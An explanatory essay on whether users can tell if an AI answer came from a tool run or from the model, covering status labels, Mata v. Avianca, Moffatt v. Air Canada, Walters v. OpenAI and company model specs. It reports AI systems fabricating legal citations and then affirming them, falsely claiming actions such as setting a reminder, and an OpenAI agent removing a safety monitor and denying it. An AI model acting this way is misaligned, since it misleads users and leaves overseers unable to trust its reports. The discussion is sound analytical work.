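If a user asks whether two medicines interact and the system replies "No interactions found", the database may have no matching entry, the lookup may have failed, or no lookup may have taken place. Only the first case gives evidence about the medicines, and the strength of that evidence depends on how complete the database is.

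Maxwell's program records four outcomes for a tool call: the tool completed it, the tool ran but reported an error, the system rejected the call before running it, or the tool crashed partway. An interface could show each outcome differently and reserve "no results" for a completed search that returned an empty list. It would also need a message for when the model made no call.

A harness can take the status directly from the record, which is safer than having the model write it, as Sethi and colleagues did. NabaOS also checks the reply against the record, and in Basu's test it caught 91.3% of replies that reported finding nothing when the tool had returned results. Such checks can't show whether a better query would have found something.

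### What products show in late 2026

Linked citations are the most familiar of these signals, and Warren and colleagues describe them as common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At least some products also show records of tool use, such as ChatGPT's Activity panel, but users have to open the panel and understand the commands. Developers can show their own users the full list of addresses that OpenAI's search retrieved, or the source extracts that Anthropic's interface appears to return with each citation.

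Basu and Maxwell have released their receipt systems as open-source software, so developers can add signed records to their own agents, but ordinary users can't add them to somebody else's chat product.

In a May 2025 survey by Warren and colleagues, 10.1% of users felt very strongly that chatbots gave them enough information to judge whether an answer was trustworthy. The most common response, from 43.3%, was "somewhat". Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer.

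### One answer with four marks

Imagine that a user asks how much a small museum earned from tickets last year, and the system replies "About £1.2 million". The harness adds one of four marks to this answer:

| Mark | What the user may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | No tool ran for this answer | Whether the figure is right, which year it describes and whether the model invented it |
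| Calculated | A program returned this figure for the input shown, such as 80,000 × £15 | Whether 80,000 people visited and paid an average of £15 |
| Searched, four pages opened | The system fetched four pages that the user can also read | Whether any of them gives the figure, and whether they are reliable |
| Search found nothing | This search returned no results | Whether another search would succeed, and where the £1.2 million came from |

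"No tool used" would be more accurate than "From memory". The harness can record that no tool ran, but the model may have copied the figure from a document that the user pasted into the chat. An answer with this mark may still be correct. In Basu's test, 71.2% of the claims without any tool evidence were correct.

"Calculated" could give the user too much confidence, because the multiplication can be correct even when one of the inputs is a guess. If the museum had only 60,000 visitors, the same calculation would give £900,000. Showing the two inputs, with a source for each, would let the user notice a guessed input.

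When a system gives a figure about a museum, a message such as "Searched, four pages opened" shows the user where to look, but the four pages could be about four different museums. Displaying a passage from the museum's annual report beside the figure would be more useful than displaying the number of pages.

"Search found nothing" is the clearest warning of the four, because the £1.2 million can't have come from that search. The user should treat the figure as unsupported until the system gives another source, and could ask the museum for its accounts.

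## Should the user, the model or the maker make the difference clear?

A message such as "Search found nothing" helps only if the maker builds it into the product and the user reads it. The user can check an answer, the model's reply can include a statement that no tool ran, and the maker can design the product to show whether an answer came from a tool or the model. Courts and developers have started to divide these tasks among the three, but they disagree about who should be responsible when something goes wrong.

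### The user's duty to check

Chat products often display a notice that answers may contain mistakes. Only the user knows whether an answer will be used in a joke or a court filing, so the user can best decide how much checking it needs. Professionals also have duties that don't depend on which tool they used.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York from 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. According to the findings of the judge, P. Kevin Castel, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to show that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT for the first time, and later testified that he had wrongly assumed it was "like a super search engine".

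Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his point, and the reply cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and in Castel's words the chatbot "complied by making them up". The citation for one invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different case, much like the real DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented articles. The text of *Varghese* cited other decisions that did not exist.

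On 15 March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that he thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. That would have been reasonable if he had used a search engine, which can only list documents that exist. Schwartz had also looked up *Varghese* himself and found nothing, but he trusted ChatGPT, which was only imitating a search, over his own lookup.

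When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Schwartz first suggested to the court that this reply had reassured him, but later suggested that it had confirmed his suspicions.

On 22 June 2023, Castel ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. LoDuca had signed the filing after reviewing only its style. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that the lawyers also had to notify their client and every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

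Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that the existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document, including people who represent themselves, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims.

The case is less clear about what an ordinary first-time user should know. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers avoided obvious warning signs and misled the court. He wrote that matters would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after 15 March. OpenAI was not a party, so Castel did not have to decide whether the company shared any responsibility.

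Castel called the submission of fake cases unprecedented, but many similar submissions have followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material. It had more than 400 entries from around the world by October 2025, and courts have continued to report such cases since. The database can't show what share of all filings contain invented citations, and it misses those that nobody noticed. AI hallucinations have also appeared outside the courts, including in a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, as Hale (2026) describes in *A major KPMG report on AI*.

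Schwartz's testimony shows a weakness of general warnings. He mistook ChatGPT for a search engine, and a notice that answers may contain mistakes wouldn't have corrected him, because search engines also return pages with mistakes. He needed to know that ChatGPT hadn't searched for anything. The notice also appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

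### What developers ask of the model

Unlike a notice at the bottom of the window, a model can correct a misunderstanding when it arises. If a user asks for more court cases, the model could reply that it has no case database and might invent citations.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The company published a revision on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as an attempt to organise the guidance around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.

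*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a rule that applies directly to imitated tools. The model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know whether this happened. If a reminder counts as something saved, the model in the 2023–24 chat logs that claimed to have set one would have broken this rule.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) shows how the company reasoned about role play. The model had to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", but it could invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user had no "reasonable expectation of truth". A user or developer could override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction, but the model was not supposed to infer that permission from context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,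 considers the revised version similar in philosophy and practice, so this reasoning probably still applies even where the wording has changed.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. Under it, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it interacts with. This standard applies to sincere assertions, so a role play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives arguing as devil's advocate and playing another character as examples of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do.

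The two companies therefore agree on the main point, that a model may invent output when the user has asked it to play a role but may not sincerely claim that a tool ran when none did.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before revising the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so they don't show how often the models broke the honesty rules. They also predate OpenAI's current models.

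A model can also give a misleading answer because the company that deploys it told it to. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a developer tells a chatbot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts the reply that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may violate its usage policies.

### When a simulated terminal stops being a game

A user might ask a chat system without tools to act as a Linux terminal and print only output, as Degrave did. The user lists a directory, creates a file and reads it back. Staying in role is harmless here because the user asked for invented files and doesn't expect them to exist. A reminder after every command would spoil the game without preventing any mistake.

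The user then enters a command for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a 32-character fingerprint that people use to check whether a file has changed. The model can easily print 32 plausible characters. This still does no harm as part of the game, although the output looks just like a real hash.

OpenAI used the same word in its 2025 Spec, in an example without role play. It recommended that the model say it wasn't sure and advise the user to run a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong hash was a violation, and a worse one if the model expressed no doubt. The model could give the hash of "hello" from memory because that hash, unlike the first word's, appears in many programming tutorials.

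Next, the user asks for the hash of a file they have just downloaded and writes that they will install the program if it matches the hash on the publisher's website. The request still looks like a terminal command, but the user now expects a true answer. A false match could lead them to install a damaged or malicious file. The model should leave the role, explain that no command has run, and give the user the command to run on their own computer. It should also say that it made up the earlier output, since the user may already have copied some of it.

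It is also a sign that users have begun to rely on the output when they ask whether it is real, mention their own files or money, or ask to send the result to somebody. The original instruction to print only output doesn't settle what the model should do at that point, because a user who asked for a performance hasn't necessarily agreed to be misled about a real download.

People can rely on output without saying so. A user might copy the hash and close the window. If the model had said at the start that it would only simulate the commands, the user would at least have known. A "No commands run" label from the harness would be more dependable, because it would stay visible without interrupting the game.

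A model with a real terminal may make the opposite mistake, treating a task as a simulation and deleting files that somebody needs. Mowshowitz quotes a rule from the October 2026 Spec that the model must treat side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. This default is sensible because carelessness with a real disk can destroy work, whereas excessive care in a game wastes only a little time. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the intended effects of a command matter just as much.

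### Advertised search and the maker's responsibility

The maker knows whether a tool ran, because its software records this, and its engineers decide when the product searches. The user can't see this information, and the model may report it wrongly. The maker also writes the advertisements that shape what users expect.

After ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, WIRED called their errors "expected behavior" for models with old training data. In CJR, the Tow Center replied that companies sell web search as the remedy for this limitation. Perplexity promised that its content came from the web "in real time", and Anthropic advertised access to information beyond Claude's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's marketing said ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". The Tow Center considers it a product defect when a product advertises this feature but fails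 to use it for a straightforward question about the news.

The Tow Center also objects to WIRED's advice that users should remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date. Users would have to anticipate that the product might not search, even though whether it does depends on signals they can't see or control. A reply that blames the user's question on misinformation makes this worse by discouraging the user from checking.

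WIRED and the Tow Center are partly answering different questions. WIRED's phrase fairly describes what a language model does without retrieval, while the Tow Center is judging a product that includes it. An expected error can still be a defect, and if the maker can predict that the model will deny recent events, the maker has more reason to have the product search for them.

The companies' promises also differ. Perplexity advertised real-time sourcing with no obvious exception, so an answer based on old data contradicts its advertisement. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would choose when to search, which leaves room for some wrong choices. The case against ChatGPT therefore depends on whether a reasonably designed chatbot would have searched for this question. Two other chatbots avoided the mistake, so a better design was probably feasible.

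"Product defect" is also a legal term, and a successful claim usually requires a recognised kind of harm, such as an injury or damaged property. Someone who was only briefly misinformed about the news would probably have a better case under rules on misleading advertising, if they had one at all. The Tow Center's argument is more convincing as a standard for judging these products than as a prediction of what a court would decide.

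### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrote that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

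Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected this and found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation, and it had to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not.

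This reasoning limits how far a company can make customers responsible for checking a chatbot's answers by adding a link, because Moffatt had a link to the correct rule and still won. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision therefore concerns a company's responsibility for its website, whether or not the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada, which the tribunal held responsible, deployed the chatbot but may not have built it.

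In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a US state court in Georgia reached a result more favourable to a model's maker. The journalist Frederick Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but later produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

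The court relied partly on the warnings Riehl had seen in OpenAI's general notices and in the conversation. It concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the false statement had caused damage. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a warning would protect OpenAI if a user had believed a false answer and lost money.

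Two German regional courts ruled on companies' liability for AI-generated statements in September 2025. The Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim on its public account about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. In Frankfurt, a doctors' association sought an order against a Google AI Overview about an operation. The court refused because it did not consider the overview false when read as a whole, but it accepted that a false overview could in principle violate competition law.

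These rulings show that a maker can't rely on the argument that the statement came from a machine. They don't establish a general rule for AI search, because they come from different legal systems and concern different kinds of harm.

### Where the positions conflict

The main conflict is over who should bear the loss when a product displays a warning and a user believes a false answer anyway. *Moffatt* and *Walters* can be reconciled because a customer who asks an airline about its own fares has good reason to believe the reply, whereas Riehl had just read that the system couldn't open the link. General search products are harder to judge because they advertise current information from the web and warn about mistakes in the same window.

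A warning should carry more weight the more specific it is. A user who ignores "No search ran for this answer" should bear more of the responsibility for an error than one who ignores "AI can make mistakes", because the first warning states what is missing. If a general warning always protected the maker, a company could profit from promising reliability while disclaiming it in small print. But warnings should count for something, because otherwise the maker would be liable even for errors that the user had been told about and could easily have avoided.

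A second conflict is between giving users control and protecting them. Someone who asks a model to act as a terminal without commentary has a legitimate interest in getting that, but a model that always complies will sometimes mislead a user who no longer treats the exchange as role play. Clearer labels in the interface would reduce this conflict but not remove it, since some users won't read them.

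The maker, the model and the user can share most of the remaining duties, because each can do something that the others can't do as well. The maker can show whether a tool ran, because the harness already has that information. If a million users each spent a minute trying to find out, they would lose almost 17,000 hours in total. The model can respond when a conversation shows that someone is about to act on invented output. The user still has to judge whether a source supports the answer and whether the answer is good enough for its purpose.

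A "No search ran" mark would have contradicted Schwartz's false assumption before he filed anything. If the model had followed the current rules, its answers would have included a warning that it could not look up cases. He would still have had a duty to read the decisions he cited. By the time he compiled the excerpts in April, he had failed to find *Varghese* himself, had read Avianca's statement that most of the cases could not be found, and had seen two court orders to produce the decisions.
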